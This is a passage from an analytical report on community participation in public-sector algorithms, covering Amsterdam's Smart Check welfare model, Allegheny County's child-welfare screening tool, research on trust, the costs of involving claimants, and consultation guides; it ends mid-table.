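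Amsterdam officials knew the risks from a national scandal in which the government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The national government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam therefore left gender and nationality out of its model and chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

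The Participation Council's 15 members included welfare recipients and advocates for them. City employees presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met its members twice more. In response to their feedback, the city cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. The members still opposed the whole idea. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

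The rarity of fraud supports part of this argument. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but also flags 5% of the other 970. About 49 honest applicants will be flagged, so about two-thirds of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong. However, Smart Check looked for errors of any importance, which are more common than fraud, and the same problem arises when caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Whether the burden is disproportionate also depends on how much harm an investigation does, which welfare recipients were well placed to judge.

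### The city's bias tests

The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. It ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, and they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

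The figure of 30% depends on how the city chose to measure fairness. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33% | 40% |

The city compared how many applicants in each group were wrongly flagged (177 and 137), because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally. But flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong (40% against 33%), so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch people.

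When one group's applications contain more errors, a model usually can't both wrongly flag the same share of each group and be right equally often about the people it flags. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups, and correctly flags 200 in the first and 100 in the second. A third of the flagged people in the first group were wrongly flagged, compared with half in the second. Choosing between the two measures means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes, and welfare recipients have at least as good a claim to make that choice as data scientists.

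To remove the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each of the 3,400 past investigations counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. Western and non-Western applicants were then about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction left the bias against men in place and widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

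Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### What the pilot showed

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry dates it to April to July. The entry also records what the city expected, so its predictions can be compared with the results, along with those of its critics:

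| Prediction | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model would treat most groups more equally than caseworkers did | City | It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others |
| It would choose cases better than caseworkers | City | It did about as well |
| It would lead to fewer needless investigations | City | Investigations increased |
| It could discriminate | Participation Council | Supported, though the groups affected had changed since the first test |
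| It could be unfair to combinations of groups, such as migrant women | De Zwart | Untested, because the analysis took one characteristic at a time |

The pilot supported none of the city's predictions. Investigations rose because more than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will flag too many people unless somebody raises the threshold. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Seeing the mismatch in the training data takes technical access, and the Participation Council is not reported to have noticed it.

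The 22% gap between women and men may have been partly due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With rates twice as high, the same relative gap would be much harder to explain as chance. The city also couldn't compare the model's decisions with caseworkers' decisions from the same months, because the model had taken over their part of the process.

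Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Members of the team wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always considered the old system discriminatory.

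The council's doubts predicted the pilot's results better than the experts' three approvals did. But the council didn't necessarily find a failure the experts had missed. Its members warned about discrimination only in general terms, and the city shared that concern, or it would not have tested for bias. The city's own testers found the specific biases in 2022 and 2023.

De Koning also doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. If that is right, its members would have objected just as strongly to a model that worked, so their objection is not much evidence that this one would fail. They objected largely on principle to a city using such a model on people who depend on the city for their income. Even a perfect pilot would not have answered that objection, and an official who dismisses one like it because the bias tests went well has misunderstood it.

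### Six meetings in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps county staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union later found it unfair to certain families. The tool uses more than 100 factors from records that include jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. The first version gave each child two scores from 1 to 20: one for the risk that the child would be placed in care within two years if the county investigated, and one for the risk that somebody would report the family again if it didn't. Supervisors can overrule any score, and they investigated only 61% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation.

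Allegheny County began using the tool in August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes community engagement as a priority and lists six meetings about the project. At three early meetings, officials collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". They then held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union.

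Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents on three American systems, including eight on the Allegheny tool. For each document, they noted who speaks, how it describes people's contributions, how officials justify their decisions and how prominently community views appear. They also looked for what affected people had said elsewhere that the document leaves out. They conclude that in Allegheny "community" meant professionals: agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose records feed the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

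Pandey and Saxena are probably right about the emphasis, but they go a little too far. The list of professionals closely matches the people whom evaluators interviewed for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), which the county commissioned. The report separately lists those who attended the community meetings, including "consumer groups". In human services, "consumers" usually means people who use the services, so some families may have had representatives at the meetings. Pandey and Saxena also quote only part of the county's account of the six meetings. They leave out the funders, whose presence supports their argument, and the open meetings, which weaken it.

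Even so, inviting a consumer group is very different from asking parents whom the county has investigated. The county was able to approach families directly for a later project. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with families who had received prevention services, with a focus on fathers.

The county's account also has some independent support. Scott Hollander, who ran an organisation that represents children in the welfare system, attended several of the meetings. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that officials had vetted the tool with many groups and taken their comments seriously. Hornby Zeller Associates report that outside stakeholders found the presentations "encouraging" and "informative". But the evaluators interviewed only a dozen people after the launch, of whom at most four came from outside the department.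 One of those worked for a foundation that the county had asked for money.

The county says that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout its development, but its FAQ doesn't give an example. One outside stakeholder told the evaluators that the county had given the same presentation at every meeting for two years. If the audience's comments had been changing the tool, the presentation would probably have changed too.

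### Objections that are missing from the record

Hornby Zeller Associates recorded some concerns. People asked about privacy, and presenters replied that the tool used only data the county already held. This only partly answers the concern, because a parent may accept that the county keeps a record of addiction treatment and still object to its use in a risk score.

People at the meetings also said the tool might preserve or worsen "racial or socioeconomic disparities". The recorded reply deals only with race. Presenters said the tool should leave less room for staff's own biases, and administrators later left race out of the model because it did little to improve accuracy. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of black children still received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. The county accepts that other factors in the model, such as criminal justice history, are correlated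 with race.

The missing reply about socioeconomic disparities matters because the tool relies on records of public services, which poorer families tend to use more. Critics therefore argue that it treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that addresses this as an objection to the design. The closest is the county's FAQ, where the county reports that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. This shows that a benefit claim doesn't always count against a family, but it doesn't explain what happened to the other 55% or whether the county should use such records at all.

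Pandey and Saxena take the poverty objection, though, from research with affected families that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, three years after the launch. Two of the five researchers had also helped to build the tool. Their research cannot show that anybody raised the objection at the earlier meetings, so the objection's absence from the documents does not establish that officials left it out. The objection was in print when the county published its later evaluations, including one in 2024, but Pandey and Saxena did not find it in those either.

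Minutes would be much better evidence of what people said. In a public records request titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Lipton asked for the minutes of all six meetings, and the county released a set of files. Pandey and Saxena's 22 documents include no minutes from Allegheny, so a fuller record may exist.

When the evaluators asked call screeners, the staff who take the reports and use the tool, how the county could have prepared them better, some said they would have liked to test the tool before launch or have a say in its design. In a later survey of 18 call screeners, 13 said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and two more said this happened often. One explained that the tool could not account for a family getting help and improving. A parent in that position could probably have told the county this before the launch.

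None of this proves that the tool does more harm than good, because the quality of a consultation doesn't determine how well the tool works. A Stanford University evaluation compared the 18 months before the tool with 18 months afterwards. It found that staff identified more children who needed help without investigating a larger share of reports, and that the gap between black and white children in case openings narrowed. But another analysis, which Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between black and white children in who was investigated, and that staff cut this to 9% using their own judgement.

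### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

Critics of consultations like these often turn to a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, when American cities were clearing and rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks participation by how much power it gives people. It has eight rungs, listed here from the bottom:

| Rungs | What happens | Arnstein's term |
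|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to win people over or change their attitudes | Non-participation |
| Informing, consultation, placation | People receive information, give opinions or sit on advisory bodies, but officials decide | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | People negotiate with officials, hold most of the votes or run the programme | Citizen power |

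Allegheny's presentations were mostly informing, with some consultation. Amsterdam's Participation Council was a standing advisory body, which Arnstein would call placation. The city could and did ignore advice it disliked, though the term seems harsh for a council whose advice changed the model.

The ladder is useful for asking who decides, but much less useful for predicting who will find failures. Twenty claimants with no vote might find a dozen faults in a chatbot, while a committee with a veto might find none. An agency that wants claimants to find faults and also have a say over the launch needs to arrange for each separately, because a veto doesn't give them extra time with the system or access to its data, and they can test it thoroughly without gaining any power over the decision.

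Pandey and Saxena add that the top of the ladder requires authority that people hold independently of the institution. Amsterdam's Participation Council was in a weak position to refuse the city anything because the city could dissolve it. The city did so in January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended. The published decision cites an evaluation that found the council system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It doesn't mention Smart Check, and it would be unfair to infer from the timing that the city was punishing the council.

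"Participation-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", is a form of co-optation in which an organisation advertises participation to make a system look more legitimate than it is. Pandey and Saxena describe how this can happen even when officials are sincere. An agency has to document its consultation, so it counts meetings and sorts comments into categories that it chose in advance. A demand to abandon the project may disappear from the summary because, unlike a request to change a variable, it doesn't fit these categories.

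*Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for people planning AI projects on the city's own website, Open Research Amsterdam, uses Smart Check as an example and credits the council with "valuable input". It says that the algorithm was eventually discontinued, but not that the council had asked for this. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, on the same site, repeats the praise and doesn't mention that the algorithm was discontinued. A civil servant who relied on these pages would think that the welfare recipients had helped to improve a system they accepted.

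Another page by Open Research Amsterdam is more open about the council's concerns over bias and personal data. It says the pilot produced positive results on the chosen measures, and the project ended because the city council had similar concerns. The investigation's figures are hard to reconcile with a positive pilot, since the city wanted fewer investigations and got more.

### How to recognise co-optation

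The clearest sign is that people are allowed to discuss how a system should work but not whether it should exist. An agency might ask claimants to choose a chatbot's tone of voice but refuse to discuss whether it should replace staff. In Amsterdam, the council did challenge in writing whether the system should exist. In Allegheny County, the published record contains questions about privacy and disparities but no discussion of whether the county should score families at all.

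Another bad sign is that nobody outside the agency can stop the launch. Neither the Participation Council nor the groups at the Allegheny meetings had this power. Some places give it to elected politicians and require them to hear an independent body first, as Oakland, California, does for police surveillance technology. The lack of a veto doesn't by itself prove co-optation, because an agency that answers to voters may have good reason to keep the final decision. But the agency should say at the start that it will keep that decision, and should not later describe the meetings as consent.

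Finally, an agency may leave no record of how it answered people. The Participation Council's feedback led to changes that outsiders can identify, such as the removal of age from the model. The city's response to the Council's argument about proportionality was closer to a prediction than an answer. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city said the model would improve proportionality by reducing unnecessary investigations, but the pilot contradicted this. In Allegheny County, there is no recorded answer specifically to the concern about socioeconomic disparities.

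Recording objections is not enough if officials don't respond to them. Detroit's police had been using facial recognition for about three years when the city council voted in 2020 to renew the contract. Tawana Petty, a local organiser, told the council that the technology was racially biased and that the city was using it against black residents. Her statement and the votes are both on record, but Pandey and Saxena point out that the council never engaged with what she said in its deliberation.

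These signs show how much influence people had, but not an official's motives. Amsterdam's officials gave the model's code to journalists who requested it, tested their own caseworkers for bias and stopped when the results were poor. People who only want cover for a decision don't behave this way. The council also made itself difficult to co-opt by withdrawing and putting its reasons in writing. If its members had kept attending meetings in the hope of further small improvements, the city could more easily have presented their attendance as support.

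### Can limited consultation still improve a system?

Officials can reply that people can improve a system without having the power to veto it. For example, claimants might point out a bad variable, which the developers then remove. Participants may reasonably prefer this to having no influence. The argument also fits what happened in York, where the city council was free to ignore residents' map of air pollution but made it official policy.

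The Amsterdam case lends this reply some support. The council's feedback led the city to drop variables before any applicant received a score, which is what pre-deployment review is meant to achieve. It is unclear how much this helped, because Lighthouse Reports compared the model before and after the city reweighted its training data, but not before and after the council's changes. Removing age may also have had little effect if other variables, such as a person's past benefits, vary with age, and the changes did not prevent the pilot from failing.

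Fixes to the model might even have made matters worse from the Participation Council's point of view, because a model with fewer obvious faults is easier to launch. People who oppose a system in principle have to decide whether to help improve it. The council made suggestions at first, then withdrew after six months. An agency shouldn't treat that withdrawal as a lack of interest, or the earlier suggestions as approval.

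In Allegheny County, public meetings may have encouraged administrators to leave race out of the model. But Hornby Zeller Associates also credit an ethical analysis and the researchers' finding that race added little accuracy, so administrators might have made the same choice without the meetings. The record shows no other change that began with a public comment.

An agency could settle such questions by publishing, for each objection, the date, who raised it, the reply, any change to the system, and whether staff had already found the problem. Keeping this record would take little work. Under a related rule in Amsterdam, the city promises to explain its choices "honestly and clearly", including when it decides against what citizens have asked for, according to Open Research Amsterdam. The first entry for Smart Check would have been the council's letter of March 2022, with the city's reasons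 for going ahead.

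## Surveys, experiments and budgets: practice, trust and cost

Officials in Amsterdam and Allegheny County at least met with people outside government before they launched their algorithms. Commercial developers seem to do this less often. Many ask outsiders to try a product, but these testers are mostly future users, and some of the people an AI system affects will never use it.

### Whom developers involve

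Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about a particular system they had worked on, so they had to describe what they did rather than what they thought best. Of the respondents, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%.

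The real gap is wider than these figures suggest, because the 11% includes developers who didn't expect their system to affect non-users at all. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply the following numbers:

| | Developers who expected an effect on the group | How many of them involved it | Developers who expected no effect | How many of them involved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) | 88 | 8 (9%) |
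| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 93 | 2 (2%) |

Thirty-six of the 42 developers who thought their system would affect non-users left those people out. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates in either row, and conclude that a group's chance of being involved didn't depend on whether the system affected it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because with so few cases the test could easily miss a real difference. Developers who expected an effect on the public were almost four times as likely to involve it as those who expected no effect, although nine in ten of those who expected one still didn't involve the public.

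The sample represents the industry poorly. The researchers found 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on participants' own accounts of their experience. A quarter had worked on AI for less than a year, and 84% lived in Europe. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so the true rates may be lower still.

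When developers involved people, their most common reasons were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the system easier to use (48%). Only 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them among their most important reasons. Few wanted to increase public trust (14%) or to give affected people some control (11%).

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management asked only about the company's reputation. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". A company where staff face such pressure could run a community panel and learn nothing from it.

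Most outside involvement came late, through tests of prototypes (42%) and usability (41%). None of the interviewees had chosen a system's purpose together with the people who would use it or be affected by it. Kallina and colleagues object to this because late testers can change only details. But a working prototype is well suited to finding failures. The bigger problem is that the wrong people, or at least too narrow a group, are testing it.

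### Research projects and red teams

Academic projects tend to involve affected people much earlier. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 articles on participatory AI design and social justice. Eighteen concerned the stage of deciding what problem a system should solve. Only four concerned deployment and monitoring, and another four covered the whole life of a system. The reviewers described participants as testers in just one article, about a project on AI for online therapy.

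This partly reflects how the reviewers searched. An article had to include "design" and "justice" in its abstract, and they left out studies of AI's effects that gave no clear advice on designing systems, which would exclude many audits. Ten of the 26 articles were also mainly theory or methods. Still, the review and the developer survey together suggest that companies show working systems to users, while researchers talk with affected communities about systems that don't yet exist. Few people in either setting seem to give a nearly finished system to people who will be affected by it but won't use it.

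Professional red-teamers test finished systems. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They were aged 20 to 35, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience of the work. Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stay invisible until after release, and they put much of the blame on resistance and inertia within organisations. This evidence comes from the interviewees' own impressions of where their work falls short, and Ren and colleagues did not have vulnerable users test the same systems for comparison.

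German employees have a stronger position than most affected people because many elect a works council, which employers must consult about new technology. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* reports that only four companies had specialised AI agreements in a 2024 survey of works councils, and 31 did in the 2025 survey. But an agreement doesn't mean that employees tested anything. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes workers' influence on how firms adopt AI as "largely unstudied".

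### Trust among the wider public

If an agency invites twenty claimants to test its chatbot, the twenty may come to trust it more. That does not show that thousands of other claimants will trust it more when they hear about the panel, or that the chatbot deserves trust. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness depends on how the system behaves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all.

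The hope that participation would make algorithms more legitimate dates back to at least 2019, when *WeBuildAI* set out to let people design the algorithms that govern their own communities, much as the public takes part in policy-making. Later researchers cite it as evidence that this is feasible and can bring an algorithm closer to participants' values, but it is harder to find out what non-participants think.

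*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on more than 3,000 people in Germany. Participants made ten choices, each between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm. In one experiment the algorithm predicted burglaries, and in the other it predicted either burglaries or skin cancer. The versions differed in running cost, in who could inspect the algorithm, and in the share of burglaries or cancers it caught. They also differed in whether the developers had asked stakeholders for their consent, asked for their opinion or not involved them.

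From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature added to an algorithm's "utility", a measure of its appeal. If two versions have utilities *A* and *B*, the share of people who prefer the first is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(*B* − *A*))

In the first experiment, catching one more burglary in every hundred raised the log-odds of people choosing an algorithm by about 0.15. Letting the police see how the algorithm works had the same effect as catching about 4.5 more burglaries in every hundred, an increase of about 0.675. If two algorithms were otherwise identical, about 66% of people would therefore choose the one the police could inspect.

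Stakeholder involvement also increased support, but less than transparency did, and effectiveness mattered most. König and colleagues found no sign that asking for consent increased support more than asking for an opinion. This weakens the hope that public pressure will give affected people real power. An agency that only wants approval may be tempted to co-opt them by holding a consultation and keeping the decision to itself, since it could gain about as much support that way.

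Participants were not good judges of effectiveness either. Those shown algorithms that caught 5 to 15% of cases were no more likely to reject them than those shown algorithms that caught 85 to 95%. They compared the versions they were shown and had no independent idea of what a good algorithm should achieve. Public support of this kind is very weak evidence that a system works.

These choices were hypothetical, and probably few participants had much to lose. König and colleagues acknowledge that people an algorithm has harmed might care more about how its makers designed it.

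A later American experiment suggests that people may care more about how they are treated in an individual case. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals for government algorithms, which varied in nine ways. They expected stakeholder engagement to increase support, but their conclusion singles out an explanation of the decision, proper notice, a chance of a hearing and human supervision. A claimant might reasonably value the right to challenge a refusal more than knowing that a small group of strangers had tested the software.

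Experiments on other public decisions give mixed results. *Shifting the power balance?* reports that 2,205 Flemish citizens thought it more legitimate to decide the future of an abandoned school through participatory methods than to leave it to elected representatives. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* reports that people were, on average, unsure about citizen panels in three US states or leaned towards distrusting them. Telling them more about how the panels worked did not increase trust, and in one case seemed to reduce it. People can easily picture themselves discussing a school building, which may explain some of the difference. An agency shouldn't assume that the public will be impressed by a panel just because its members were.

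Asking for opinions and then ignoring them may not build trust. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three countries that invited public comments on AI policy. It found that the governments made little effort to hear from a diverse range of people and did not respond properly to what they heard. Aaronson and Moreno consider this unlikely to build trust, although they did not test this experimentally.

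### Trust among the people who take part

Taking part can improve people's opinion of the organiser without convincing them that the product is good. Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller (2025), in *From Participation to Trust?*, ran an online experiment in which 725 people had different levels of involvement in designing an article. Active participants thought the scientist kinder and more honest, but not more expert, and they did not find the article more believable. If claimants react the same way, a test session might persuade them that the agency means well while leaving them appropriately cautious about the chatbot's answers.

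Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences of policy issues and an interactive display to show them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw a decision that went against their own preference. Using the display still increased trust, perceived legitimacy and understanding of other people's views.

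Participants in Fulay's experiment trusted the process more even though they still opposed the outcome. In a democracy this is often desirable, since somebody loses every vote and it helps if the losers accept the result. It would be much less desirable if the losers were right about a dangerous fault. An agency could use the same technique to make claimants feel better about a chatbot it does not intend to fix.

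Trust can also grow while a known problem remains. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, evaluated patient involvement in AI-Multiply, a British project on people with several long-term illnesses. Patients wanted the AI to predict quality of life, periods of wellness and independence. The project's researchers had planned to predict outcomes such as hospital readmission and death, and the health records contained little information about what the patients cared about. Trust between patients and researchers still grew over time.

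The study had no comparison group, and some of the original 30 members dropped out, so those who stayed may have been the more trusting ones. The trust may also have been justified, because the researchers were open about the limits of the data. But the patients had correctly pointed out that the records didn't cover quality of life, and their growing trust didn't fix that limitation.

### When trust rises and the failures remain

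Trust can do harm. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 claimants and gives 100 of them the wrong answer. If half of all claimants follow its advice without checking, about 50 will act on a wrong answer. If the agency then announces that claimants helped to test the chatbot, and the share who follow its advice without checking rises to 80%, about 80 will.

| | Wrong answers | Claimants who follow a wrong answer |
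|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 100 | 50 |
| After it, with nothing fixed | 100 | 80 |
| After it, with half the errors fixed | 50 | 40 |

The announcement alone harms another 30 people. To leave claimants no worse off on this measure, the agency would have to cut the wrong answers to about 62 (50 / 0.8). More trust also means that more people follow the 900 correct answers, so the agency should aim for trust that depends on how good the chatbot is, rather than try to make everyone suspicious.

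An experiment could check this using two versions of the chatbot, one with the faults that claimants found and one without. Half the people using each version would hear that claimants had tested it. If this news raised trust in the faulty version just as much, the news would be working as an advertisement. The experimenters should also record how many people act on a wrong answer, since that matters more than how they rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

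### Time, people and pay

Some projects need only an hour of each person's time, while others last for years:

| Project | Affected people | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about the land-use model near Madrid | 7 | About an hour each |
| Red-teaming by graduates in South Korea | 20 | 2 to 2.5 hours each |
| Search-engine workshops in Glasgow | 21 | 2.5 hours each |
| Flood research group in Pickering | 5 to 8 | Six meetings over about a year, plus field visits |
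| Patient advisory group in Cambridge | 5 | Two years of meetings |
| AI-Multiply's main patient group | 30 at first | Mostly one-hour sessions |

The South Korean participants received $38 each, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Paying all 20 cost about $760, excluding the cost of the researchers, screening and counselling. Pickering had six or seven researchers for at most eight residents. In AI-Multiply, running the patient group became so much work that six of the public contributors and another researcher joined the management team.

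Recruitment also takes time, and some recruits will leave. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' study of what the British public wants to know about government algorithms, recruited 36 people, and 32 finished. For the Cambridge group, Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues (2022) report in *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* that a member of staff met all nine applicants, of whom five became fully involved and one advised from a distance. An agency that wants 20 claimants to finish would need to start with about 23 people at the first rate and 36 at the second.

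Researchers can learn things in a longer project that they might not in a short session. At one patient's suggestion, the Cambridge researchers studied whether kidney function recovers when people with bipolar disorder stop taking lithium. The same patient warned that some people take the drug only in the few days before a blood test so that it shows up, which would make their records suggest steady use. Banerjee and colleagues had not realised this, and changed their analysis to allow for it.

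This is a good example of lived experience exposing a false assumption in the data. It doesn't show that two years of meetings were necessary, since a patient might have mentioned the problem in a single interview about how people really take lithium. The researchers also didn't ask outside psychiatrists, some of whom might have known about it.

Expert checks cost money too. Even if a euro were worth only a dollar, the €35,000 that Amsterdam paid Deloitte for its work on Smart Check would cover the South Korean payment for about 920 participants. The comparison isn't fair, because it leaves out the cost of the staff needed to recruit participants, run the sessions and check their reports. Deloitte approved the project, and there is no published count of the faults it found, so nobody can work out what the city paid per fault.

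### Cost per added finding

A fairer comparison would divide the full cost of each group by the number of valid failures it adds. None of the projects above published enough to do this, so **the following calculation is an illustration with invented costs.** It uses the earlier example in which claimants submit 60 reports about a chatbot. Thirty are valid, and 18 of those describe failures that a first team of experts had missed.

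Suppose it costs $6,000 to recruit the claimants, pay them and run the session, and $100 of staff time to check each report. Then:

cost per added finding = (session cost + checking cost × number of reports) / added findings

With 60 reports this is (6,000 + 100 × 60) / 18, or about $667. The number of reports depends on the share that are false alarms. If that share is *f*, claimants have to submit 30 / (1 − *f*) reports to produce 30 valid ones:

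| False alarms | Reports to check | Total cost | Cost per added finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | $10,000 | $556 |
| 50% | 60 | $12,000 | $667 |
| 75% | 120 | $18,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | 300 | $36,000 | $2,000 |

False alarms raise the cost of each added finding only a little at first, but much more as their rate climbs. An increase from 25% to 50% adds $111, while an increase from 75% to 90% doubles the cost.

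An agency that tries to save money by telling claimants to report only what they are sure about may end up paying more for each added finding. If the instruction halves the 30 false alarms among 60 reports but also suppresses three of the 18 added findings, staff check 42 reports and each added finding costs (6,000 + 4,200) / 15, or $680, slightly more than before. Cutting participants' pay would not save much either. If the claimants received the South Korean rate, doubling it would add only $42 to the cost of each added finding.

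The agency could instead hire a second team of experts, which in the earlier example submits 50 reports and finds 12 new failures. If its session also costs $6,000, each new failure found costs (6,000 + 5,000) / 12, or about $917. Testing with claimants costs less per new failure as long as fewer than about 71% of their reports are false alarms.

The order of testing changes these prices if, as before, five of the 18 failures the claimants find are also among the second expert team's 12. Claimants who test after the experts add only 13 failures, at $923 each, while experts who test after the claimants add only seven, at $1,571 each. Whichever group tests later looks like worse value, so an agency that always brings in claimants last will tend to underestimate their contribution.

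The claimants found three serious failures and the second expert team found six, so each serious failure cost $4,000 to find with the claimants and $1,833 with the experts. On these invented figures, an agency that wants to find as many failures as possible should invite the claimants, and one that mainly fears serious failures should hire the second team.

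## Guides and legal rules for community input before launch

Several organisations have published guides that an agency can use to consult claimants before it launches a chatbot. The guides are generally better at explaining how to consult people than at saying what must happen afterwards. So far, the law requires less than the guides recommend.

### Data & Society's toolkit

The research institute Data & Society published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* in May 2026. It wrote the toolkit with the GovAI Coalition, a network of government agencies, mainly for city staff who are considering or piloting an AI system. The toolkit's premise is that an agency without a large technical team can still learn a lot about a system's likely effects by talking to the people it will affect.

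Staff first choose which community organisations to approach, then write to them. For a benefits chatbot, these might include a disability charity and a tenants' union. Each group attends two sessions, which its organisation can co-host. The first is a 90-minute interactive lecture on AI. In the second, staff present the proposed system for ten minutes or more, and the group spends an hour discussing its hopes, expectations and concerns. Staff then use a template to analyse what people said and write a report. Data & Society recommends publishing the report and sharing it with the groups.

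The toolkit's list of resources includes interpreters, childcare, snacks, gift cards for participants and a payment to each host organisation. An agency that worked with four organisations would hold eight sessions totalling about twelve hours, and preparation would take much longer than the sessions themselves.

This is a fairly cheap way to get advice while the agency can still drop the idea or choose a different product. Data & Society recommends starting when the agency is still defining the problem, before it asks suppliers for information. But in the standard session, people discuss a system that staff have described to them. Claimants who hear about a chatbot might warn that people will be afraid to admit a mistake to it, but they won't discover that it gives the wrong deadline, because they haven't used it. The agency could look for such errors by adding a session in which people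 use a working version, which would fit the toolkit's advice to combine pilots with engagement.

The toolkit gives the least guidance on how agencies should turn input into decisions. Data & Society expects the process to reveal risks that the agency can reduce, and sometimes a better way to solve the original problem. But the toolkit doesn't specify how serious an objection must be to stop a project, or who decides. It draws on 18 months of piloting but includes no results, so readers can't tell whether any agency changed its plans.

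### Who chooses, what people see and who can say no

Two other guides cover similar topics. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the consultancy SocietyInside consulted more than 300 people and groups to develop ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025). Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, published *Guidance for Inclusive AI*.

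| | Who chooses participants | What participants may see | Can participants stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | Agency staff, through community organisations | A presentation about the system and, ideally, the final report | No veto, but staff may rethink the project |
| ECNL | The organiser, preferably with a trusted outside partner | Briefings, data sheets and records of changes, within the limits of trade secrets | No veto, but ending the project should be possible |
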